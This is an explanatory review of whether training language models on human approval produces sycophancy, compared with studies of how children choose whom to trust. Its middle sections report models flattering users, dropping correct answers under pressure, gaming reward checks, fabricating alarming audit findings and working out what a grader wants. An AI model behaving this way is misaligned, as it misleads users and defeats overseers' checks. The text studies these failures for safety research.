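The children did not distinguish between the two properties. Their ratings of how smart, how nice and how well-intentioned she was all fell slightly. This looks more like a weakening halo effect than an inference that she was a clever deceiver. A halo effect also appeared in an earlier study that Ronfard and Lane describe, in which five-year-olds, but not four-year-olds, expected the more accurate of two speakers to be the one who shares her toys.

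A general good impression of the informant does not explain the children's choices in the game either. They quickly stopped following her, sooner than the adults did, while still thinking almost as well of her as before. Neither a general dislike of her nor a worked-out theory of her motives led them to try the other cup. They may have tracked only how often she was right about the stickers, which both an associative learner and a reasoning one could do.

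## What does training on human approval teach a language model?

A language model trained on human approval can be rewarded for a wrong answer if people like it, whereas a child in the sticker game who follows a wrong answer misses the sticker, whatever anyone thinks of her choice.

### How the training works

Developers start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage. The training text contains true statements, false statements and polite agreement, so a base model can produce all three. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models.

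Human approval then enters through the reward model, which developers fit to raters' comparisons of two answers, A and B. It gives every answer a score, r, and the usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The training data doesn't include which answers were true, so the reward model can learn about truth only through what raters preferred.

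In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Shapira and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average reward minus 1/β times a measure of how far the model has moved, so a large β means strong pressure towards reward. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

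Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Commercial training also uses signals other than human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, as well as for answers that users like.

### A worked example

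A woman wrongly thinks that her lease lets her leave early without a penalty, and asks a chatbot to confirm it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters give truth a weight of 1 and agreement with the user a weight of 1.5. The false answer that agrees with her scores 1.5, and the true answer that disagrees scores 1. With that difference of 0.5, raters prefer the false answer about 62 per cent of the time.

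With the same weights, the true answer would have scored 2.5 and the false one 0 if the woman had been right, and raters would have chosen the true one 92 per cent of the time. If she had given no opinion, they would have chosen it 73 per cent of the time. So this reward carries information about truth, and it favours the false answer only when the user is mistaken.

Reinforcement learning can turn raters' modest preference for a false answer into a strong tendency for the model to give it. Suppose the model gives the false answer 20 per cent of the time before this stage. That rises to 29 per cent with β at 1, 65 per cent with β at 4, and 97 per cent with β at 10, even though more than a third of the raters' choices went against the false answer.

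Developers can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being false and agreeable, the chance of getting at least one such answer is 59 per cent with four answers and 97 per cent with 16. The reward model would give such an answer the highest score.

### Where raters can check

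The weight of 1 for truth reflects both how much raters care about truth and how well they can recognise it. Few raters know much about leases. Suppose they would give 5 points to an answer they knew to be true, but are only 60 per cent sure which answer that is. On average they give the true answer 3 points for truth and the false one 2. The difference is still 1, which is less than the 1.5 points the false answer gets for agreeing.

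The table shows what happens as the raters become more confident. The last column assumes that the model gave the true answer 80 per cent of the time beforehand and that β is 4.

| How sure raters are of the true answer | How often they prefer it | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 1% |
| 60% | 38% | 35% |
| 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 97% | over 99.9% |

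With these weights, the fault disappears and training makes the model more truthful once raters are more than 65 per cent sure. Raters don't need to be experts, as long as they know enough for their concern about truth to outweigh the appeal of agreement. For example, a lawyer's ratings would improve the model's answers about the lease.

This assumes that raters care more about accuracy than agreement when they can see that an answer is false. If they still prefer answers that flatter the user, better checking won't help. The example also treats each question separately, but one reward model scores answers on every subject. If questions about leases teach it to reward agreement, it may also give some credit for agreement in arithmetic, where raters could easily have checked the answers.

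The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak pressure, the change in how often a model agrees is about β times the covariance between agreement and reward, measured on the model's answers before training. In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, so a β of 1 should add about 8 percentage points (the exact figure is 9). If the model had started by giving the false answer only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward would add about half a point. A model that rarely gives the false answer to begin with is therefore partly protected from a biased reward, but unlimited pressure would overcome that protection.

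In their computational experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this gap predicted the direction in which the trained models' behavior changed. These results support the mechanism, but we can't tell from them how much of the sycophancy in released models it causes.

### Whether sycophancy grows during training

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that chat models would often drop a correct answer when a user objected, and traced this to preference models that favoured agreeable responses. But Perez and colleagues had reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it.

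Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) think the two camps were measuring different behaviours. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, including at least one base model and one later descendant from each. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded the probability of each option, not only the final choice.

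This let them separate two quantities that a count of changed answers mixes together. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to another one, measured in log-odds. The push is how much that lead falls when somebody suggests the other answer. The answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 will flip an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

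Base models already moved towards a suggestion placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave some speakers more weight than others. Later training made every model firmer, multiplying the typical lead of its preferred answer by between two and twenty. Trained models therefore changed their answers less often than base models, even though the suggestion influenced them no less. Firmer models are not necessarily more accurate, since they also change their wrong answers less often.

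The result was different in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply included no reason to change the answer and no alternative. The base models gave up 20 per cent or fewer of their answers at nearly every level of firmness. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly.

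A reply that named a wrong option was even more persuasive. The trained models switched to that option on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. In most model families, the models gave up firm answers almost as readily as less firm ones. A model that treated the user's reply as evidence should yield more readily where it was less sure. Qwen2.5 Instruct did this and kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, so training doesn't have to make models yield indiscriminately.

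These results support part of the approval objection, since something in the later training teaches models to give way when a user objects. But it isn't clear that the comparisons cause this. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons, and DPO then made it give way less. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues also cite work by Blank and colleagues (2026), which found that the tendency grew mainly at the preference stage, and work by Genadi and colleagues (2026), in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time.

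Supervised fine-tuning also involves human approval, because the model imitates answers that somebody thought were good. If many of those answers politely apologize to users who objected, a model could learn to back down when users object through imitation alone. A better reward model would not prevent this, because the fault would be in the examples.

The main experiments used models that are small by current standards (seven or eight billion parameters) and conversations of only two turns. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering might be less likely to change their answers when a user objects without giving a reason, or they might generate justifications for changing them.

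### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of a released model becoming more sycophantic is GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, staff saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

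The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

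A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how an extra signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs ratings score the flattering one 3 points above the honest one. If the ratings make up 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.6. If they make up 30 per cent, with the same scores, the flattering one leads by 0.2.

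Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Asking users whether they like a model can't reveal that it has learned to please them at the expense of accuracy, because this measures the same thing that the training rewarded. The expert testers, who were judging the behaviour itself, came closer to noticing the problem.

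The case is better evidence of the consequences than of the causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs ratings. Still, its account fits the worked example well, because users were often rating answers that agreed with them, and many had no way to check those answers.

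### Rewards that don't depend on approval

Developers can avoid raters' mistakes by having a program check the answer. With this kind of verifiable reward, the program compares the model's solution to a known one, runs its code against unit tests, or puts its proof through a proof checker. This is much closer to the sticker game. A false answer earns nothing however agreeable it is, so the third step of the approval objection, that people approve of some false answers, doesn't apply.

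These rewards work only where somebody can write a check, and a check can be narrower than the task. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, but the test tries only three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists will pass and earn the reward, even though it doesn't sort anything.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, define reward hacking as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way, and note that developers have reported it in recent frontier models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested for it with four games that each contained a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

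Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the problem while training a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first scored the auditor on how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on target models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor gamed both rewards by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

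Training worked better with a judge that compared two investigations of the same target. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. So comparing two answers can give a better training signal than a simple check, if the judge can see enough of the work. The weakness of preference training comes from what the judge can't see rather than from the use of comparisons.

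Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating has a similar limit. Hu and colleagues point out that monitors miss some cheating, so the penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also removed some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, though they used only small models and simple monitors.

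### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to produce whatever earns reward without any idea of a grader, much as Heyes's planet follows an ellipse without any idea of one. It could also learn to work out what the grader wants and supply it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this second habit reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on a test, reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating, and so solves the task properly. The developers can't identify this motive from the answer, because the model has done just what they wanted.

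*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test for reward-seeking. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about what different authorities prefer. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour differed. They put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

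They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
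|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

How honestly the late version behaved therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. When it believed the grader valued honesty, it was more honest than the early version.

However, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The promise task alone would be weak evidence about the effect of training, but later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on average across 14 coding evaluations. These evaluations used harmless matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks. Training had little or no effect when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so later versions were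 probably not just acting more readily on anything they had read.

The researchers also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating ones.

These experiments use an automated grader, and the o3 run did not train the model to please raters, so none of this evidence concerns human warmth or flattery. It is still relevant to the approval objection because it shows that a model can still learn to satisfy its grader when automatic checks replace people.

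### Why such habits spread

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in nearly every task, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with lists. Such arguments are mostly qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical framework for comparing and testing them. The framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and they report that experiments with several training set-ups and models supported it.

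A trait can spread during training without earning reward itself if it tends to accompany something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the change in a trait to the covariance between that trait and reproductive success. In one experiment, the reward depended on the quality of a model's action, and the researchers made an arbitrary trait more or less common among the good actions. Traits associated with good actions became more common during training, and those associated with poor actions became rarer. The equation closely matched both changes. An agreeable manner could spread in the same way if the better answers in training happened to be more agreeable, even if no rater cared about agreement.

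The experiment also showed that a trait can't spread if none of the model's actions display it to begin with. This may help explain why *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), did not reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. Olmo may rarely have reasoned about graders before that training, which would have left little to reinforce, or the training may have been too short or too uniform. Counting how often each model reasoned about its grader at the start would help distinguish these explanations.

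## Can language models tell a reliable source from an insistent or interested one?

A language model comes closest to the position of a child choosing between informants in conversations after training, when what users tell it can affect its answers but doesn't change the model itself. Yao and colleagues found that trained models often drop correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason. But the user was always wrong in those conversations, so the results don't show whether the models would have yielded more readily to someone who was right.

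### Two forecasters by a river

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a task close to the conflicting-informants task. The models read about a village where Oren and Teo each forecast the level of the river every week. Over 20 weeks, one had been right 18 times and the other 10, about what guessing would give. Guan switched which name had the better record, as Pasquini and colleagues had done with the colours of the women's shirts. When asked whom they would consult, all six models chose the better forecaster at least 96 per cent of the time. In Sobel and Finiasz's meta-analysis, children chose to ask the better speaker 67 per cent of the time.

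The models had an advantage in this comparison because the log was in front of them for every question, so they didn't need to remember who had been right. The size of the record's effect is more informative. Suppose a reader adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to each record. The better forecaster would then be right 19 times in 22 (86 per cent) and the other 11 times in 22 (50 per cent). If high and low water are equally likely, a new forecast should be 36 percentage points more credible when it comes from the better forecaster. The actual differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5.

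Guan also had the forecasters explain events in the village, such as a recurring fever. Five models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence about hidden natural causes, such as conditions in the goat pens, but at most 6 points more about spirits. Credence in spirits started near zero, so the models might have had no room to lower it. But when they answered as residents of a village where people believed in spirits, three of the five still gave the forecasters' records much less weight on spirits than on natural causes, though Qwen3.5 did not. Preschoolers similarly followed a dog expert about dogs but not about artefacts. However, DeepSeek-V3 also gave the better river forecaster 31.5 points more credence on claims about God and the afterlife.

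All six models also gave the forecaster's better record less weight on questions about natural causes when he said a river spirit told him the answers than when he said he read a marked post in the water. Four-year-olds similarly preferred a puppet that knew the animals' names to one that needed Ted's help. Two of the models discounted a forecaster who relied on intuition about as much, so for them the lack of a checkable method may have mattered more than the spirit.

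Robotics researchers had already tried the children's version of the task. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes an experiment in which two people named familiar objects for a humanoid robot and then gave a new object different names. The robot's designers had programmed it to distinguish reliable informants from unreliable ones, so the experiment can't show what a language model learns from its training. Neither the robot experiment, as the review describes it, nor Guan's has an equivalent of Clara's smiles, so both are versions of the basic task, in which pleasantness doesn't compete with accuracy.

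Models do less well when they have to act on what they know about a source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions that came with a prediction and a statement of how often the predictor was right. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, moved towards the predicted answer even when the predictor was said to be right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance with four options, or 0 per cent of the time. A predictor that is always wrong is useful because it rules out one option. Most three-year-olds made the equivalent inference in Mascaro and Morin's coin experiment.

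Models can also have difficulty judging two speakers separately. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models took instructions from two partners with different speaking habits, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. When the instructions were complete, the speaker made no difference. When they were incomplete, a GPT model adjusted to each partner much as people did, while Claude's ratings differed by only 0.1 points. Gemini carried its mistrust of one partner over to the next, which few human participants did.

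The best recent models can use a record very well, at least when the rules are explicit. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to rely on the partner, check the work or help. Each scenario states the costs and how the partner behaves, so they could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent.

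The weaker models were often too cautious. In one scenario, testing a junior colleague's work cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and every model except Sol paid for the test. In another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a contract with performance incentives after a partner succeeded, although they could safely have kept the ordinary one. After the partner failed, the incentive contract would have been enough, but they chose a more expensive guarantee. They were right to choose more protection after the failure than after the success.

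### A user who won't accept the answer

Being cautious towards a partner is different from standing up to the person in the conversation. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), users challenged seven models, arguing for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the correct answer when it was wrong. To choose the questions, the researchers screened about 1,860 on subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept those that a model answered the same way four times. They tested each model on up to 150 questions it consistently got right and up to 150 it consistently got wrong.

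Users challenged the model by simply disagreeing, claiming expertise ("I'm a licensed professional in this field"), repeating their answer up to five times, or citing a textbook without reporting what it said. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. In a comparison condition, the user only asked the model to double-check.

Basta and colleagues borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. The hit rate H is how often a model gives way to a user who is right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it gives way to one who is wrong. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

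d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model distinguishes users who are right from those who are wrong. It is zero if the model gives way to both equally often. Response bias (c) is negative if the model tends to give way and positive if it tends not to.

For example, when users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave way to 60.8 per cent of those who were right and 6.7 per cent of those who were wrong. As z-scores, these rates are 0.27 and −1.50, so d′ is 0.27 + 1.50 = 1.77 and c is −½(0.27 − 1.50), or about 0.61. (The published figures, 1.75 and 0.60, include a small statistical correction.) A model that gave way to 97 per cent of right users and 54 per cent of wrong ones would tell them apart about as well, with a d′ of 1.78, but its c would be −0.99 because it gave way much more readily.

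The table shows the results for users who claimed expertise.

| Model | Gave way to wrong users | Gave way to right users | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% | 56% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 3B | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 8B | 66% | 88% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| Ministral 14B | 75% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
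| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% | too near 100% to estimate | too near 100% to estimate |

Across all types of challenge, the two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to wrong users at most 25 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 gave in 96 to 100 per cent of the time, whether or not the user was right. But it changed only 4 per cent of its correct answers when the user asked it to double-check, so it was responding to the challenge and not just to a chance to reconsider.

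A test that measured only whether these models accept corrections would rank Llama first and the GPT-6 models last. Experiments that give children only one speaker, who is accurate, have the same problem. The GPT-6 models were also firm when they were wrong, keeping their wrong answer more than half the time when a user who was right merely disagreed.

Five of the seven models were more likely to give way when users cited sources the models couldn't look up. Such citations also made four models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek gave way to 97 per cent of wrong users who cited an invented textbook and 93 per cent of right users who cited a real one. More forceful wording had little effect on most models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Those models were most vulnerable to repetition. GPT-6 Luna gave up 25 per cent of its correct answers to a user who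 kept repeating a wrong one, compared with 4 per cent to a user who disagreed more and more strongly, although the repetition went on for two more turns.

The researchers tried two instructions to make models more discerning. The first was not to simply agree with the user. The second, longer one was to treat insistence and claimed expertise as reasons to re-check an answer, and to change it only if the re-check or other evidence supported the change. With the longer instruction, Llama gave way to wrong users who claimed expertise 11 per cent of the time, down from 97, but it also accepted only 38 per cent of correct challenges, down from 99. GPT-6 Luna likewise gave way less often to both correct and wrong users, and its d′ did not reliably improve. Only Llama's discrimination improved, and part of that gain may arise because d′ is hard to measure in a model that gives way almost every time,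 as Llama had before.

None of these users had a track record, and right and wrong users said much the same things. Unless it recognised a real textbook, a model could tell right users from wrong ones only by reconsidering the question. So d′ here measures something closer to what the toddlers did on the sloping walkway, when they checked their mothers' advice against what they could see, than to how a girl works out whether Ruth or Clara knows more words. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty, which would affect d′ even if the model ignored the user.

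Most of the challenges also ended by asking the model to change its answer. A model might comply because developers train it to follow instructions, much as Corriveau and Harris's preschoolers named the wrong line out of deference. The experiment had no equivalent of the rabbit's bridge, where children could show what they really thought about the same lines. But Basta and colleagues separately tested models under pressure as customer-support agents, who could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five models never made the change without confirmation, including Llama and DeepSeek, which had given up many correct answers. These models had a written policy and a reliable signal to check, so the result shows that models that give way in an argument don't necessarily give way on everything, but not that they privately kept their original answers.

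### Advice from someone who gains by it

Llama 3.3 looks much more discerning when the advice comes from someone other than the user. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave it and nine other models scenarios like those Oktar and colleagues had used with adults, in which advisers of varying closeness might receive a bonus for a recommendation. They asked each model how much it trusted each adviser, how attractive the bonus was, and how good the recommended option was. They then used the rational model of advice to calculate what the third answer should be, given the first two.

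A correlation of 1 would mean that a language model's opinions of the options rose and fell exactly as the rational model predicted from the language model's own trust and incentive ratings. The average correlation was 0.88 for Llama 3.3 and 0.91 for GPT-4o, but between 0.29 and 0.61 for three much smaller models. Models that reasoned at length did worse than the other large ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to it, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

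Another experiment tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to give them. Two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones were in a picture, and one of them had easier pictures. The player with the harder pictures then either received the other's advice or secretly saw the other's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, shifted their estimates further towards an answer they had secretly seen than towards one offered as advice. They also shifted further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. This is sensible, because a rival may have a reason to lie when giving advice but not when answering privately. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the models shifted further towards the other player's answer in every condition, including after advice.

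The models' judgments matched the rational model much less well when Wu and colleagues used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos. They removed the brand names and asked the models to rate each product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to 0.03–0.31. The models' judgments also generally matched the rational model better for short segments than for long ones, possibly because the other details in long segments reduced the weight the models gave to the speaker's motives.

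The models may not have believed the advertisements, despite the low correlations. A model that rated every sponsored product as poor would also have a low correlation, because its ratings wouldn't vary with the channel's trustworthiness or incentives. All 300 channels had been paid, so their incentives probably differed less than those of a partner with nothing to gain and a stranger with a $1,000 bonus. The transcripts also described the products, which gave the models other reasons to rate them high or low. The results show that models which weigh motives carefully in a short story don't use them in the same way in a longer text.

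### Advice the model could have checked

In both of these studies, the models could do little to check whether the speaker was right. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Five models played ten puzzles alone and then with another model as an adviser. The adviser had the solution and tried either to help the player or to make it fail.

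Without advice, GPT-5 solved every puzzle and Grok 4 Fast solved 98 per cent. Judging by their scores, GPT-5 still solved 44 of 50 puzzles with malicious advisers, but Grok solved only 12. Grok could usually have succeeded by ignoring the advice, which the toddlers on the walkway were better at doing.

When models with an adviser failed puzzles that they could solve alone, they generally reasoned less than they had without one. They reasoned more than they had alone when they solved such puzzles despite malicious advice. This suggests that they avoided being misled by working the puzzles out themselves, and that bad advice hurt their performance partly by replacing that reasoning.

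A warning that the adviser might be malicious helped some models. With it, GPT-5 solved 49 of 50 puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as it had alone, but Grok still did much worse than it had alone. However, Robinson and colleagues gave the warning only to players whose advisers were malicious. Gemini might have become better at recognising bad advice or started to ignore all advice, as Llama ignored correct challenges when Basta and colleagues told it to be careful. Testing the warning with helpful advisers would distinguish these explanations.

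Models can also fail to check a source when nobody is pressing them to agree. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models read a group chat where four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, most sources put this share at about 82 per cent, but an analyst put it at 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03, based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size should give an interval of about 47 to 51, and an interval as narrow as the analyst's would need more than ten million customers.

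When the models reviewed claims of this kind alone, they identified this specific flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. But in the group chat, adding impossible statistics to a description of the analyst's method drew the models' estimates towards the analyst's about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the interval as suspiciously narrow, but the model still gave the analyst significant weight. However, an analyst who described an inappropriate method in elaborate jargon had little more influence than one who gave no method.

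The comparison with the models' solitary reviews is not quite fair. In those reviews, the experimenters had told the models to act as statistical reviewers and look for problems, and the models criticised every valid claim too. In the group chat, their task was to estimate a number. Pradhan and Goley therefore also added instructions to the group chat, including a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that the instructions made the models more sceptical in general, not better at telling good statistics from bad, because the models that came to trust impossible statistics less also came to trust valid ones less.

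Their figures are more encouraging for two models, which the checklist helped to tell impossible statistics from valid ones, though it also lowered their trust in the valid ones. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. GPT-5.4 also lost much more trust in the impossible statistics than in the valid ones. The checklist made Qwen trust both kinds more.

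### Whether reward training is responsible

Training for human approval could explain these failures, because the reward stands for the user's approval. Llama 3.3 chose the better forecaster in Guan's village and discounted self-interested recommendations, yet gave way to nearly every user who challenged it. We would expect this behavior from a model that had learned to please the user without losing its ability to judge other people. But the experiments also differed in their questions and tasks, and a habit of obeying requests would produce much the same pattern.

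Comparing models doesn't settle the matter either, because GPT-6 and Llama 3.3 differ in size, age, training data and how much they reason before answering, as well as in the rewards their developers used. Size alone can't explain Basta and colleagues' results, because Llama gave in more often than Ministral models less than a quarter of its size. Nobody outside the company that trained GPT-6 knows enough about its training to say which part made it more discerning.

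Wu and colleagues argue that their results contradict the worry that the way developers train models keeps them from being vigilant. The results do show that models can still be largely vigilant after training on human feedback, at least in short scenarios. They can't show whether that training made the models more or less vigilant, because the researchers didn't test the same models before it. Guan has the same problem explaining why models treat spiritual claims differently, and suggests comparing base and trained versions of an open model.

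Pradhan and Goley report that later training made models more responsive to whether a source's method sounded appropriate, but didn't teach them to check the numbers. One of the stages they examined used verifiable rewards, which train a model to reason correctly from the figures in a problem. Those figures are nearly always sound, so the model gets little practice at doubting them. If that explanation is right, replacing human approval with automatic checks would not be enough to make a model question what a source tells it.

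## Do the child studies answer the objection that feedback teaches only approval?

Someone could use the experiments with children to answer the approval objection like this:

1. Children learn language from people who smile at them, praise them and correct them.
2. When an accurate speaker and an approving one disagree, children believe the accurate one.
3. So learning amid social feedback doesn't limit a learner to what people approve of.
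4. Language models lack this safeguard, so the objection applies to them and not to children.

There is decent evidence that children aged four and older prefer accurate speakers when they can easily tell who knows more. Three-year-olds show no such preference when the less reliable speaker is the more pleasant one, and many older children believe praise over an expert's criticism. The argument also has problems that better evidence about whom children believe wouldn't fix.

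### What parents approve of

Children grow up amid social feedback, but approval may play little part in how they learn language. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published a study of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. The parents' approval depended more on whether a remark was true than on whether it was grammatical. Eve's mother approved when Eve said "Her curl my hair", since she was curling Eve's hair at the time. Sarah's "There's the animal farmhouse" was grammatical, but her mother disapproved because the building was a lighthouse.

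Brown and Hanlon concluded that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that approval depended on correct syntax, as quoted in Seedhouse's history of the idea that parents don't explicitly correct children's grammar. *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) found the same with 40 mothers and their children. However, the mothers of two-year-olds repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones, so children could still learn something about grammar from the replies.

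If approval didn't depend on grammar, these children probably didn't learn grammar from it. Their success therefore can't show what happens when approval does shape a learner. Similarly, a base language model writes grammatically before any rater has seen its answers.

These findings also make a child's true statements harder to interpret. Sarah would have learned to call a lighthouse a lighthouse even if she had cared only about pleasing her mother. Her mother could see the building, so her approval was a good guide to the truth, as a rater's is when the rater can check an answer. If her mother had been mistaken about the building, Sarah would have learned the mistake from the same approval.

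Three families are too few to show how parents in general behave, and Brown and Hanlon studied what parents said, not how often they smiled. Small children also talk mostly about things in front of them, so a parent can easily tell if they are right. Approval may depend much less on accuracy when a child shows her mother a drawing, which the mother might praise even if she corrects every mistake the child makes about lighthouses.

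### Choosing a speaker and resisting a reward

Even if children always believed the accurate speaker, approval could still strongly influence them. A man can hire a blunt, careful accountant instead of a charming one and still keep retelling whichever of his jokes gets a laugh. The conflicting-informants task tests only whom children choose to believe. The girl chooses between Ruth and Clara, but nobody praises her for saying "fendle" and then checks whether she has come to believe it's the right word.

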